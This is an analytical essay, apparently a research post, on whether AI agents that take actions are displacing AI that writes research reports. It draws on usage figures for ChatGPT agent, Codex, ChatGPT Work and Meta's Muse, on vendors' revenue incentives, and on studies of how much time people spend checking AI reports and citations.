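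The companies talk as if people were the bottleneck. When it introduced Scout, Microsoft complained that "most systems still stop at answering the question" and said the real gain was in following through. A diagram in Anthropic's *Choosing between Claude Cowork or Chat* labels chat "serial", because the user asks, follows up and assembles the output, and Cowork "parallel", because Claude reads files, searches and drafts at the same time. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork* promises that users won't need to copy anything from a chat into a file. This is close to Gwern's argument from Amdahl's law, with the user as the part that doesn't get faster.

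However, all of this is sales material, and companies describe almost every new office product as a way to save time. None of these statements includes a measurement of how much time people spent on the steps that the agent removed. When Cowork came out, Axios noted that AI companies were racing to sell agents while many of their customers were still struggling to see any productivity benefit. This suggests that vendors were not simply responding to proven savings, although the agents were new and companies can take years to reorganize around a technology.

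The companies' agents relieved users of remembering to ask, copying text between programs and assembling documents. But the companies mostly kept the steps where users approve payments and messages, even though an agent may wait hours for a response, which suggests that speed was not their only concern.

Press coverage shows the companies copying one another's features. BGR's *Claude’s big upgrade supposedly does deep research faster than ChatGPT* (2025) described Research as Anthropic's version of its rivals' deep research and the company as approaching "feature parity". TechRadar's *Gemini's new Scheduled Actions feature* presented Google's scheduled actions as catching up with ChatGPT's Tasks, which were five months older. Google, OpenAI and Perplexity gave their report-writing tools the same name, Deep Research.

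Some launches were too close together for one to have prompted the other. Comet came out about a week before ChatGPT agent, and Google announced Spark two weeks before Microsoft announced Scout. No company designs and builds such a product in two weeks, so these pairs must have shared earlier causes. One may have been OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that became popular in early 2026. Gizmodo's *Google comes for OpenClaw with Gemini Spark, a personal AI agent* credits it with starting the craze that large companies then joined, and TechRadar's *'A new category of agents'* (2026) compares Scout to it.

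OpenClaw's popularity is better evidence of demand than anything the vendors said, because people installed it without a large company advertising it to them. However, its early users were probably enthusiasts who were more comfortable than most people with giving software control of their accounts. Copying between companies doesn't count against Gwern's argument, which requires rivals to follow whoever succeeds first. It would count against the argument if companies, afraid of seeming behind, were copying features that hardly anyone used, but launch dates don't show whether the copied features were popular.

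Release dates give some support to the idea that improved models drove these extensions. In October 2024, Anthropic released an agent that could control a computer, but tests at the time found it slow and unreliable, according to Liberal.gr's *Η Anthropic παρουσιάζει τον Claude, έναν AI πράκτορα ενσωματωμένο στον Chrome*, a Greek report based on TechCrunch's coverage. In Anthropic's notes, three of the five updates to the Chrome extension in 2025 fall on the same day as a new model, including the November update that introduced scheduled tasks and opened the extension to everyone on the Max plan. Google announced Spark alongside Gemini 3.5, the model it runs on. But companies like to announce things together, so a shared date doesn't prove that the product had to wait for the model, and Anthropic released Cowork in a month when it released no new model.

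Company statements support the same conclusion. Microsoft attributes Copilot Cowork to a new kind of product in which software around a model lets it plan, act, test the result and correct itself. InfoQ's *Anthropic's Code with Claude Announces Managed Agents, Proactive Workflows, Capability Curve* (2026) reports that the main theme of Anthropic's developer event in May 2026 was what sudden jumps in model ability mean for product design. Citron's remark about Gemini acting for its users dates from December 2024, before OpenAI had released Operator or deep research. Citron tied that ability to Gemini getting "better and better", so Google was already planning an agent and expected improved models to make it possible.

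Better models made agents possible in 2025 and 2026, but they also write better reports, so companies could have used the improvement for research alone.

Each company chose where to put its agent based on the browser or workplace software it controlled. Google and Microsoft own email, calendar and document software that many people use at work, and they built their agents into it. The Next Web's *Gemini Spark, a 24/7 agentic assistant you can email like a colleague* (2026) notes Spark's built-in links to Gmail and Google's other office apps, and Microsoft builds Work IQ, a system that learns how a company works, into Word, Outlook and Teams. Perplexity and Anthropic had no such software, so Perplexity made its own browser, while Anthropic made an extension for Google's and later put Claude Tag in Slack. The Next Web's *Anthropic launches Claude Tag, an always-on AI teammate* describes team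 chat as the place "where most knowledge work already happens".

In 2025, when it seemed that a judge might force Google to sell Chrome, Perplexity made an unsolicited offer of $34.5 billion for the browser, Liberal.gr reported. The offer was considerably higher than investors' valuation of Perplexity itself, which shows how much controlling a browser can be worth. A company that values a browser this highly has an incentive to release a browsing agent even if most of its users only want answers, because the agent gives people a reason to switch browsers.

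This motive is hard to separate from the others, since a tool that writes reports also benefits from access to the user's email and open tabs. Owning the software people work in has also not let companies keep rivals out. Claude can now send email through Microsoft 365, and Microsoft sells its customers an agent it built with Anthropic.

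## What users chose and what companies earned

If AI that acts is displacing AI that only advises, people should be moving their time and money to agents. The first large test went badly for agents. ChatGPT agent, which could research and act in one run, reached about 4 million paying weekly users around its launch in July 2025, a person with knowledge of the product told The Information, a technology news site. That was about 11% of ChatGPT's 35 million paying weekly users. A few months later, the agent had fewer than 1 million.

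OpenAI had wanted 10% of ChatGPT's weekly users to use the agent. If the target included people who didn't pay, it meant 68 million people, and usage peaked at only 0.6% of ChatGPT's users. If it covered only subscribers, the agent met the target at launch and then fell far below it. OpenAI also halved its forecast for 2025 revenue from selling agents, to $1.4 billion.

Subscribers had deep research and ChatGPT agent on the same plan, so they had a nearly fair choice between the two kinds of AI. Even in the agent's best week, about nine in ten didn't use it. A weekly count misses people who might want an agent only a few times a year, such as to book a vacation, but that doesn't explain why most of the early users left.

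According to The Information's source, people didn't quite know what to do with a general-purpose agent that used a browser. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Agent reportedly lost 75% of its users* adds that some people didn't know the agent existed, and that it had problems with speed, reliability and security. The article also describes the name as confusing, because OpenAI already called deep research an agent and ordinary ChatGPT could browse the web and write code.

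Most of these reasons are consistent with Gwern's argument, which allows that people may reject agents that are considerably worse than the alternative. A company can also fix a bad name. But if people really want finished tasks, it is harder to explain why those with an agent couldn't think of anything for it to do. The Information notes that ChatGPT's users also overlook many of its other abilities, such as diagnosing a sick houseplant from a photo. The problem may have been that an empty text box gives people few ideas, whether the AI behind it acts or advises.

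OpenAI responded to the agent's failure partly by turning to more specialized products, because users understand what they are for, according to The Decoder. The Decoder's example is Shopping Research, which it describes as essentially a version of deep research for finding products. Like deep research, it advises users instead of acting for them.

### Codex and ChatGPT Work

OpenAI's next agents drew many more users. Codex, its coding agent, had 3 million weekly users in spring 2026, according to OpenAI's *Next phase of enterprise AI*, and 5 million by the end of May. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026) reported that Codex and ChatGPT Work together passed 10 million in July, less than two weeks after ChatGPT Work came out. By September 29, they had more than 35 million, according to Business Standard.

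| Date | Product | Weekly users |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | 4 million, all paying |
| Late 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Under 1 million, all paying |
| Spring 2026 | Codex | 3 million |
| End of May 2026 | Codex | Over 5 million |
| July 2026 | Codex and ChatGPT Work | 10 million |
| September 2026 | Codex and ChatGPT Work | Over 35 million |
| September 2026 | ChatGPT | Over 1.2 billion |

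The September figure for agents equals about 3% of ChatGPT's weekly users, roughly five times the share that ChatGPT agent had at its peak. OpenAI has apparently not published a newer count for these agents, or any count for dots. On December 2, it disclosed that more than 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, Mediasat reported. If all 35 million agent users were among them, about a third of subscribers would be using an agent, but some agent users may be on free plans.

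Many of these people are programmers. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports that developers were still the largest group of Codex users in June and that other knowledge workers made up about 20%. At that share, only about 7 million of the 35 million users in September would have been people other than developers, or 0.6% of ChatGPT's users, the same share that ChatGPT agent reached at its peak. The real number is probably a good deal higher, because other knowledge workers were joining more than three times as fast as developers and OpenAI designed ChatGPT Work for them. The 35 million total combines Codex and ChatGPT Work, so we can't tell how much higher.

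Coding also suits agents unusually well. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), a study of Codex's users, points out that the results of software development are comparatively easy to verify. A programmer can run the code and see whether it works. Someone who asks why a competitor keeps cutting prices has no similar test for the answer, so the popularity of coding agents doesn't show that people would also let an agent act on research.

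Even when other workers use an agent, they may be asking it for a report. Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) lists data analysis, research, and producing things like memos and spreadsheets as the fastest-growing uses of Codex among knowledge workers, with research growing by 37% a week. Someone who asks Codex for a market report counts as an agent user, although they could have asked deep research for the same report.

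In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) studied 177,436 tools that developers had published for agents from many companies. These tools use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI to other software. Stein classified each tool by whether it lets an agent read data, reason about data or change something. Between November 2024 and February 2026, tools for changing things rose from 27% to 65% of downloads. Much of the increase came from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer.

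This is the clearest sign of a shift from reading to acting, but the shift is mostly among programmers, since software tools made up about 90% of downloads. Stein also counts running code and editing files as actions, even though an agent can do both without changing anything outside its own workspace. The data measure how often people installed a tool, not how often agents used it, and they exclude the ready-made connections that most ordinary users would add inside a chatbot.

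User counts are an even poorer guide to revenue. Someone who tries ChatGPT Work once in a week counts the same as someone whose agents run all day. Mediasat reports that OpenAI takes in $10 billion a quarter and has more than 100 million paying users, while Anthropic made $17 billion in its last quarter and has disclosed about 40 million customers. That is about $100 a quarter per paying user at OpenAI and $425 per customer at Anthropic. The companies may define a customer differently, and both also sell their models to other businesses. Agents may account for part of the gap, because they can use far more computing than a conversation, but neither revenue figure separates agents from chat.

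### Meta's Muse

Meta's personal agent Muse, released in the US on September 8, 2026, is better evidence about ordinary consumers because it isn't mainly for coding. According to RTTNews' *Meta Launches Personal AI Agent Muse In UK* (2026), it can fill in forms, book travel and shop, but needs the user's approval before buying something or sending an email.

The analytics company Sensor Tower estimates that Americans downloaded Meta's Muse about 10.2 million times in 40 days, according to EconoTimes' *Meta’s Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (2026). Only 11 other apps had reached 10 million that quickly. A few weeks after the launch, more than 3 million people were giving Muse at least one prompt a week, and more than 4 million were using it in some way, according to internal data described in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*. That matched ChatGPT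 agent's peak of 4 million users, though those users were all paying subscribers and Muse is free for most tasks.

People also let Muse spend money. On October 21, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors that engaged shoppers averaged more than $200 per purchase, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter. More than a quarter of weekly users had used Muse to shop, which implies that most hadn't bought anything through it. Still, if Muse had about 4 million weekly users, a quarter would be around a million people, which is strong evidence that some consumers want an AI to carry out a decision as well as inform it.

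Meta paid heavily for this growth. Sensor Tower estimates that Muse accounted for 39% of Meta's advertising spending in the first weeks of October, up from 23% in September. Downloads therefore partly reflect Meta's advertising, and whether people keep using the app matters more.

Estimates of how well Muse keeps its users conflict. Sensor Tower found that 73% of new users came back the day after installing Muse, almost twice ChatGPT's rate, but that ChatGPT was ahead from about the eighth day, according to *Meta Platforms Aktie Prognose* (2026), a German investor page. After seven days, 30% of Muse's US users were still coming back. Apptopia, another analytics company, found that people who installed Muse in September were about five percentage points more likely to still be using it after four weeks than new users of ChatGPT or Claude had been earlier in the year. Its incomplete data for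 October showed a possible decline. ChatGPT agent lost most of its users within a few months, and Muse, which is less than three months old, could still do the same.

Muse also doesn't seem to have taken users from chatbots. According to HeadTopics' *Apptopiaデータ分析*, a Japanese summary of Apptopia's data, 76% of ChatGPT users who tried Muse were still using ChatGPT 45 days later, compared with 60% of those who hadn't tried it. For Claude, the figures were 68% and 54%. Muse probably didn't cause this difference, because people who try new AI apps are likely to be keener users already. But if Muse were replacing chatbots, we would expect the people who tried it to leave them sooner. The comparison doesn't fully settle the dispute, since ChatGPT and Claude also offer agents.

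Unlike a report, an agent also needs other companies' cooperation. Amazon has blocked Muse from shopping on its site, while Walmart, Sephora and Best Buy have agreed to work with Meta, according to International Business Times Australia's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Tops 3.4 Million Downloads and Hits No. 1*. Muse could presumably still recommend a product that Amazon sells, but users would have to buy it themselves. Many users may also refuse to give an agent the access it needs. In a survey of 1,500 US consumers cited in the same article, 58% said they wouldn't share their passwords with any AI agent.

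### Are people still asking for advice?

Usage figures for deep research would be the obvious evidence of whether agents are displacing reports, but OpenAI has apparently never published them. We therefore can't compare the decline of ChatGPT agent with any trend in deep research. Most subscribers ignored the agent, but we don't know whether they were using deep research, ordinary chat or neither for the same purposes.

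OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports what people use ChatGPT for, and separates "asking", which means looking for information or clarification, from "doing", which means getting ChatGPT to produce something or perform a task. People are more than twice as likely to use it for "doing" at work as outside work, where "asking" is still the largest category. These categories don't show whether people use ChatGPT as an autonomous agent, despite what the title suggests, because "doing" includes tasks like editing a cover letter that the applicant still has to send.

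These data also cover only the plans that individuals buy. An earlier release in the series, OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026), excludes Codex and ChatGPT's business and education products. Chatterji, Holtz and Rakholia (2026), in *How Organizations Use AI*, partly fill this gap with data on ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large companies, through March 2026. They found that use was growing quickly because more companies were adopting it and existing customers were using it more. Employees used it for writing, technical work, communication and drawing together information. Companies were therefore still paying for a good deal of help with research and writing more than a year after the first agents came out, although these categories don't show whether a person or the AI acted on the result.

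Perplexity's figures have a similar problem. The company had more than 100 million monthly users in April 2026, according to TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia*, but that total counts users of both its search tools and its agents. As companies combine the two in one app, it will become harder to tell which one attracted users.

OpenEvidence offers a cleaner test because it mainly sells answers. Doctors ask its search engine a clinical question and get an answer with citations to medical journals. It supported about 18 million consultations by US doctors in December 2025, up from about 3 million a month a year earlier, according to a company press release. Investors valued the company at $1 billion in February 2025 and $12 billion in January 2026. By September 2026 it was worth $15 billion, according to Mint's *What is OpenEvidence, the ‘ChatGPT for doctors’*.

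OpenEvidence's revenue has also grown quickly. The company made over $100 million in 2025, its chief executive said in an interview covered by ZDNet Korea's *'의사를 위한 챗GPT' 오픈에비던스, 기업가치 16조…1년새 12배 껑충*. Realtid's *AI-tjänst för läkare exploderar i USA*, a Swedish article based partly on the Financial Times, puts the company's expected advertising revenue for 2026 at $400 million to $500 million. That is about a third of what OpenAI expected to earn from all its agents in 2025, though OpenEvidence's product serves a single profession. Nearly two thirds of US doctors reportedly use it.

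This growth came while the large AI companies were releasing their agents, so the arrival of agents didn't end demand for advice. It also fits the argument that the reader is sometimes the customer. OpenEvidence's announced plans are largely for more research, including work on clinical trials and, later, on finding new drugs. But several hospitals have built it into their electronic health records, the software doctors use to order tests and prescribe drugs. A company in that position could fairly easily add the ability to place orders, much as Karnofsky's scheme implies.

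OpenEvidence, which only gives advice, may face more competition from other AI advisers than from agents. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell healthcare products, and Realtid cites a study in Nature in which general models from Google and OpenAI beat OpenEvidence on some clinical tests. If doctors switched to those models, OpenEvidence would lose users even without competition from agents.

Other research products may not have done as well as OpenEvidence. Elicit and Consensus help people search scientific papers, and Google's NotebookLM answers questions about documents the user provides. All three mainly advise, but they serve students and researchers, who are worth much less to advertisers than people who prescribe drugs. OpenEvidence's success shows that an advisory product can thrive in a favorable market, but we can infer little from it about how these three are doing.

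### How sellers earn from agents

Companies have reasons to sell agents regardless of how much time the agents save. OpenAI sells three Pro plans above its $20 Plus plan, which cost $100, $200 and $500 a month and include larger allowances for ChatGPT Work and Codex. According to OpenAI, subscribers to the $500 plan also get a faster version of its GPT-6 Astra model, which draws on their allowance first and then on any credits they have bought. Business customers pay for ChatGPT Work by usage, though administrators can cap spending.

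In *The Work Now Within Reach* (2026), Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, writes that subscriptions and usage-based pricing "let customers spend more as they find more value". Customers can spend more on reports as well as agents, but a person can only read so many reports, whereas agents can keep working while nobody is reading. Friar says OpenAI's research organization uses 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labor. Axios reports that more than 60% of Codex users run several tasks at once at some point in the day.

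Suppose a consultant has time to read ten reports a week and pays $2 for each, so the seller earns $20. The consultant then sets up an agent that checks on a client's suppliers every hour, at 25 cents a check, and delivers a short summary on Friday. At 168 checks a week, the seller earns $42. The consultant may think this is worth the money, but they might have saved only a few minutes. The seller's revenue more than doubles because the number of checks no longer depends on how much the consultant can read.

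Companies that sell AI tools can also earn commissions on purchases. Zuckerberg wants Meta to earn a percentage of what people buy through Muse. At a hypothetical rate of 3%, a $200 purchase would bring in $6, so four such purchases a month would earn Meta more than its $20 subscription. A tool that only recommends products can earn commissions too. In November 2025, OpenAI expected about 20% of its future revenue to come from new features such as shopping tools and advertising, and its new shopping assistant might eventually earn commissions, according to Business Standard's *ChatGPT likely to have 220 mn paying subscribers every week by 2030*. But someone who reads a recommendation may buy the product elsewhere or not at all, so a company has a much clearer claim to a fee when its agent completes the purchase.

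This creates pressure toward agents even when the user has plenty of time. For example, a retired person might happily spend an afternoon comparing washing machines. Gwern's argument that slow humans hold up the work gives them no reason to use an agent, because nothing is waiting for them. Meta would still earn more if Muse bought the machine, so the company has a reason to advertise Muse to them, give it away and make buying through it very easy. The growth of agents therefore doesn't prove that people were holding up the work, since companies would promote agents either way.

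However, the pressure depends on what customers pay for. Muse gives each agent a virtual computer in Meta's data centers, which is expensive. Zuckerberg named this as one reason Meta hadn't released Muse worldwide, and he wants to make it more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. If a customer pays a flat fee, every extra hour an agent works adds to the seller's costs but not its revenue. This gives sellers a reason to set limits on use, such as the 40 requests a month that Plus subscribers got with ChatGPT agent.

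For now, OpenAI is giving away a lot of agent work to attract users. For the first month, it didn't count dots toward customers' allowances, and large companies can use them at no extra cost until January 13, 2027. In October, it doubled the allowance for ChatGPT Work and Codex on two of its Pro plans without raising the price. Current use may therefore overstate how much people would use agents if they paid the full cost.

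Companies that earn money from ads can have a reason to build tools that advise users rather than act for them. OpenEvidence is free for doctors and earns most of its money from ads, so it needs doctors to look at the screen. An agent that read the evidence and ordered the treatment by itself would remove the audience that drug companies pay to reach. OpenAI also shows ads to free ChatGPT users, which gives it a financial reason to keep them reading, even as it earns more from business customers whose agents work on their own.

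## Whether people are the slow step in research

Gwern's argument from Amdahl's law depends on how much of a research task people still do once an AI does the reading. Surveys and experiments from 2026 suggest that a good deal of the remaining human time goes into checking what the AI wrote. Letting the AI send emails or place orders doesn't by itself reduce the checking it needs.

### Four human steps

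When an AI does the searching and reading, a person still has to specify the task, check the results, decide what to do about them and carry out the decision. OpenAI's *Deep research* (2025), a guide to using the product at work, covers most of this. It tells users to write down their goal, scope, timeframe and preferred format, to choose sources if they need to, and to review the key claims and citations in the finished report. It also suggests ways to use the report, such as turning a comparison of two vendors into a scorecard and an email asking for bids.

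The ability to take outside actions removes only the last step, carrying out the decision. Someone who wants an agent to book a hotel still has to say which city and how much they want to pay. Pulse and dots reduce the work of specifying a task, but they can do that without the ability to act. An agent can take over deciding only if the person has settled the matter in advance, as in the washing machine example. The person still has to check the AI's work, because it can misread a price or a contract whether or not it places the order.

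### Where the time goes in one task

In an illustrative example with invented numbers, an office manager has to choose a new internet provider. Without AI, the manager spends 10 minutes writing down what the office needs, 300 minutes searching and reading, 60 minutes checking prices and contract terms, 20 minutes deciding, and 30 minutes filling in forms and canceling the old contract. An AI report writer does the searching and reading in 20 minutes. An agent also fills in the forms, and the manager spends 5 minutes on approval.

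| Minutes | Specify | Search and read | Check | Decide | Carry out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 10 | 300 | 60 | 20 | 30 | 420 |
| Report writer | 10 | 20 | 60 | 20 | 30 | 140 |
| Report writer, no checking | 10 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 30 | 80 |
| Agent | 10 | 20 | 60 | 20 | 5 | 115 |
| Agent, no checking | 10 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 5 | 55 |

The report writer saves 280 minutes without taking any outside action. Letting the AI act saves another 25 minutes, while skipping the check saves 60 and doesn't require an agent. A manager who trusts the report and fills in the forms finishes in 80 minutes, well before one who uses an agent but checks its work.

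The result depends on how long each step takes. If checking takes an hour and approval takes 5 minutes, having the agent act saves more time than skipping the check only if a person would need over 65 minutes to carry out the decision. That could happen if the manager had to move 40 phone lines or apply for permits in several cities. Some research leaves nothing for an agent to do, because the reader only wanted to form an opinion or prepare for a conversation.

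The example may also overstate how much time the report writer saves. A manager who has spent five hours reading providers' websites will probably notice a price that looks wrong. One who starts with a finished report has less to compare it with, so checking it properly could take more than an hour.

People who have stopped checking reports also have more reason to let an AI act on them. Switching from the report writer to the agent saves 25 minutes whether or not a manager checks. That is 18% of the total time for a manager who checks, which falls from 140 minutes to 115, and 31% for one who doesn't.

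### Daily reports

Human attention is an even tighter limit on scheduled work. In another invented example, a restaurant owner has an AI check every day for food recalls and new hygiene rules. It produces 30 reports a month, each taking 20 minutes to read, but only two contain anything the owner needs to know. Sending only those two would cut the owner's reading time from 600 minutes a month to 40.

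Suppose the owner also needs 30 minutes to deal with each of the two problems, and an agent could reduce this to 5 minutes spent approving its work. The agent would save 50 minutes a month, compared with the 560 that filtering saves. OpenAI's monitoring tasks already do this filtering, which isn't an outside action.

People usually request a one-off report because they want to know something, so the number of reports roughly follows their interest. Scheduled reports arrive whether or not anyone is interested. The owner specifies the task once, the AI does the searching, and on most days there is nothing to decide or carry out. Reading is then almost the only human work left, and every run adds more of it. Ten such jobs would produce 100 hours of reading a month, which nobody running a restaurant has time for. Filtering would reduce that to less than seven hours.

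But a filter can also hide important reports from the owner. The owner might notice if a report misstates the date of a recall, but not if the filter drops the recall altogether. A filter that misses one important report in ten would lose two or three of this owner's 24 important reports each year. Each month, the owner could check three of the reports the filter withheld, which would bring the total to 100 minutes, but this would have only about an 11% chance of catching any particular mistake. So the owner might rely on a bad filter for years before finding out.

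### What scientists and office workers report

The best data on where AI moves the slow step in research come from a survey of 637 scientists in the US and the UK. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combined the survey with data on 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini and an inventory of more than 2,600 specialized AI models. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put into more research. But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, compared with about 25% who said it had shrunk.

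In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall reports that about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to a later stage of research, such as experiments or data collection. Of the scientists who saved time, 89% spent more than a tenth of that time checking AI outputs, and 46% spent more than a quarter. For someone who saves seven hours a week, a quarter is an hour and 45 minutes.

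These are scientists' own estimates, and people often misjudge how long their work would have taken without AI. The participants came from online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. Google led the study and sells the AI in question, although a growing backlog and a large checking burden are not findings that would help sell it. The backlog is also hard to interpret because the study didn't assess the quality of the untested hypotheses, and leaving bad ones untested would be less of a loss.

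In laboratory science, the slow step is often an experiment rather than a person reading a report. A July 2026 essay from Google DeepMind gives an example. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, and his team spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads antibiotic resistance. In 2024, before the team had published its answer, Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist, the company's research agent. Within two days it returned five possible explanations and ranked the team's own first. Having that idea at the start would have saved the team years, according to the essay. They would still have needed to test it, along with any other explanations that looked plausible.

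An AI that could run experiments would help with this kind of delay, so Gwern's case for outside action is stronger here than in the office manager's example. But progress depends on equipment as well as permission to act. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford who has built virtual automated labs, told Hall that researchers can so far automate only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry. Animal work is much harder to automate, and automated laboratories can be extremely expensive.

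In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), Codreanu says that in the physical sciences, checking an AI's prediction and doing the experiment can be the same thing. In health and the life sciences, where scientists reported putting the highest share of their saved time into validation, checking can mean testing in a wet lab. Computational fields can do the whole cycle on a computer, though they may still run short of computing power or good data. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) makes a similar point about theoretical computer science, where formal languages such as Lean let a computer check a result. Checking then takes much less work, and people don't have to trust the AI that found the result, but no comparable method exists for a report on which internet provider to choose.

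Scientists also don't follow up on many AI answers. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analyzed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists on a special ChatGPT plan. The scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests, and did so more often when a request needed more expertise. They may have checked other answers outside the chat, for example by opening a paper or rerunning a calculation. In a related survey of 251 scientists, described in UA.News' *More than two-thirds of scientists used ChatGPT to search for ideas*, about 45% said that having to check or correct answers limited how useful the model was, but respondents estimated that AI let them finish research tasks nearly twice as fast.

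Office workers report a heavier burden. The Work AI Institute surveyed 6,000 digital workers in the US, the UK and Australia between December 2025 and January 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI is cutting hours of office work* (2026), they said AI saved them about 11 hours a week, but they spent more than six hours checking its output, fixing mistakes and rerunning prompts. These chores took up 37% of their time with AI, compared with 36% for using it to produce work. The study attributes some of the wasted time to gathering files and background knowledge for the AI. The institute's sponsor, Glean, has an interest in that finding because it sells AI tools that help companies find internal information.

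A Gallup survey of 21,648 US employees suggests that the burden is less widespread. Among those who used AI at least a few times a week, 52% said they spent less time gathering information, and only 21% said they spent more time checking and correcting output, according to the Saudi news report *الذكاء الاصطناعي لا يقلل وقت العمل كما تتوهم.. هل تعرف لماذا؟* in Okaz. Both results could be right, because Gallup asked whether checking time had changed, while the Work AI Institute asked how many hours it took. An employee who used to spend an hour a day correcting colleagues' drafts, and now spends that hour correcting an AI's, would report no change to Gallup but an hour a day to the Institute.

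### How often the sources support the claims

How much checking a report needs depends on how often it is wrong. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write cited answers to research questions drawn from a set of 130, then retrieved each cited page. For the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the pages were on the right topic. But the pages supported only 39% (GPT-5 Mini) to 77% (Claude Opus 4.5) of the claims attached to them. So a reader who clicks a link and glances at the headline will usually be reassured, even when the page doesn't support the claim.

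The test probably makes the reports look worse than they are. An AI judge decided whether each cited page supported the claim and counted anything uncertain or missing as a failure. The method also assumed that a citation at the end of a passage covered every uncited sentence before it. A true statement could fail because the writer cited the wrong page or meant the citation for a different sentence. The researchers calibrated the judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand. They tested the models inside their own research agent, so commercial deep research products may do better.

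Other tests give different figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that on an earlier benchmark of 100 PhD-level tasks, the cited pages supported 78% of claims from OpenAI's deep research and 94% from Claude with search. On DRACO, a benchmark of 100 tasks based on real use of Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy. The benchmarks use different questions and scoring rules, so the lower numbers don't show that the products got worse. At these support rates, a report with 100 cited claims would contain 6 to 61 that the reader couldn't confirm from the cited page.

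Some of those claims would be false, and others would only lack a proper source. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) separates these cases by tracing each faulty sentence to the part of the system that introduced it. One part may invent a claim that no source supports. Another may repeat a statement that an earlier part left uncited, or drop the citation from a statement that had one. A developer would fix these faults in different places, but a reader who finds no support in the cited page can't tell them apart without more research.

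Longer searches can make the problem worse. Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150 for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Opus 4.6, although nearly all the links still worked. Longer searches do improve results on BrowseComp, but that benchmark scores one short answer, while Onweller and colleagues score every cited statement in a report. A system can find the right answer after a long search and still attribute statements to the wrong pages. The freedom to gather information, which is the best support for Gwern's second argument, may therefore leave people with more to check.

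Sending a faulty report back to the AI may not help either. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), revised reports from OpenAI's deep research had on average 7.0 fewer supported claims and 11.2 fewer citations. When Perplexity's Sonar deep research reviewed and revised its own reports, 68% of the new versions had no citations. A person who asks for one correction may then have to check the whole report again.

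### How long checking takes

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, timed 162 people as they checked AI answers about three news articles on threatened animals. The questions included where a study took place and what it found. Each person judged 15 answers, about 30% of which were deliberately wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw an AI-written explanation.

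| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per answer | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Correct judgments | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught (calculated) | about 74% | about 81% | about 40% |

The last row follows from the other figures, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. If *r* is the share of correct judgments and *a* the share of answers accepted, people caught a fraction ½ + (*r* − *a*)/0.6 of the wrong ones. The groups were there to catch wrong answers, and they differed greatly in how many they caught, even though their overall accuracy didn't differ significantly. People who read the AI explanation were the fastest and no less confident than the others, but they approved nearly everything, so they were right about most of the correct answers and missed most of the wrong ones.

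At 45.8 seconds per answer, the office manager could check about 79 claims in 60 minutes. The number would probably be lower for a real report, because the participants had only three short articles to search and already knew which one contained the answer. They were also members of the public with no stake in the result, and professionals might be more careful.

Difficult claims take far longer to check. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) write in *DeepFact* that checking one claim in a technical report can take hours and that a single report may contain hundreds of claims. They asked PhD-level specialists to check 40 claims sampled from each report in their own fields. The researchers hid claims whose status they already knew among these, and the specialists had to do well on the hidden claims to earn full pay. The specialists judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Four in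 five of the hidden claims contained planted errors, so at least about half of the specialists' mistakes must have been missed errors.

The specialists did much better when AI checkers challenged their verdicts and supplied evidence. After four rounds of settling such disputes, their accuracy on the hidden claims reached 90.9%, though some of the gain may have come from looking at the same claims again. In the *DeepFact* study, an AI had to argue against the existing verdict, which gave the specialists a reason to look harder. In the study by Irons and colleagues, by contrast, the researchers told the AI to justify the answer, and people mostly went along with it.

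### What better accuracy would change

More accurate reports wouldn't make each claim quicker to check. If 23% of claims lack support, as with the best model in the test by Onweller and colleagues, a careful reader who spends 45.8 seconds on each claim finds a problem about every three minutes. If only 1% lack support, the reader finds one about every 76 minutes. Checking becomes much less rewarding, and at some point a sensible person stops doing it.

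Let *p* be the chance that a report contains an error serious enough to change the decision, *c* the chance that checking catches it, and *L* the time it would cost to put right later. Checking for *t* minutes is worthwhile if

*p* × *c* × *L* > *t*.

Suppose the office manager catches 74% of serious errors in an hour, and a bad contract would take ten hours to undo. The check saves time on average only if the chance of a serious error is above about 14%. If undoing the contract would take 100 hours, the threshold falls to about 1.4%. As reports improve, people could reasonably stop checking research on minor purchases long before they stop checking legal or medical research. In the table, the time they spend checking minor purchases would drop directly from 60 minutes to zero, rather than falling to 30 first.

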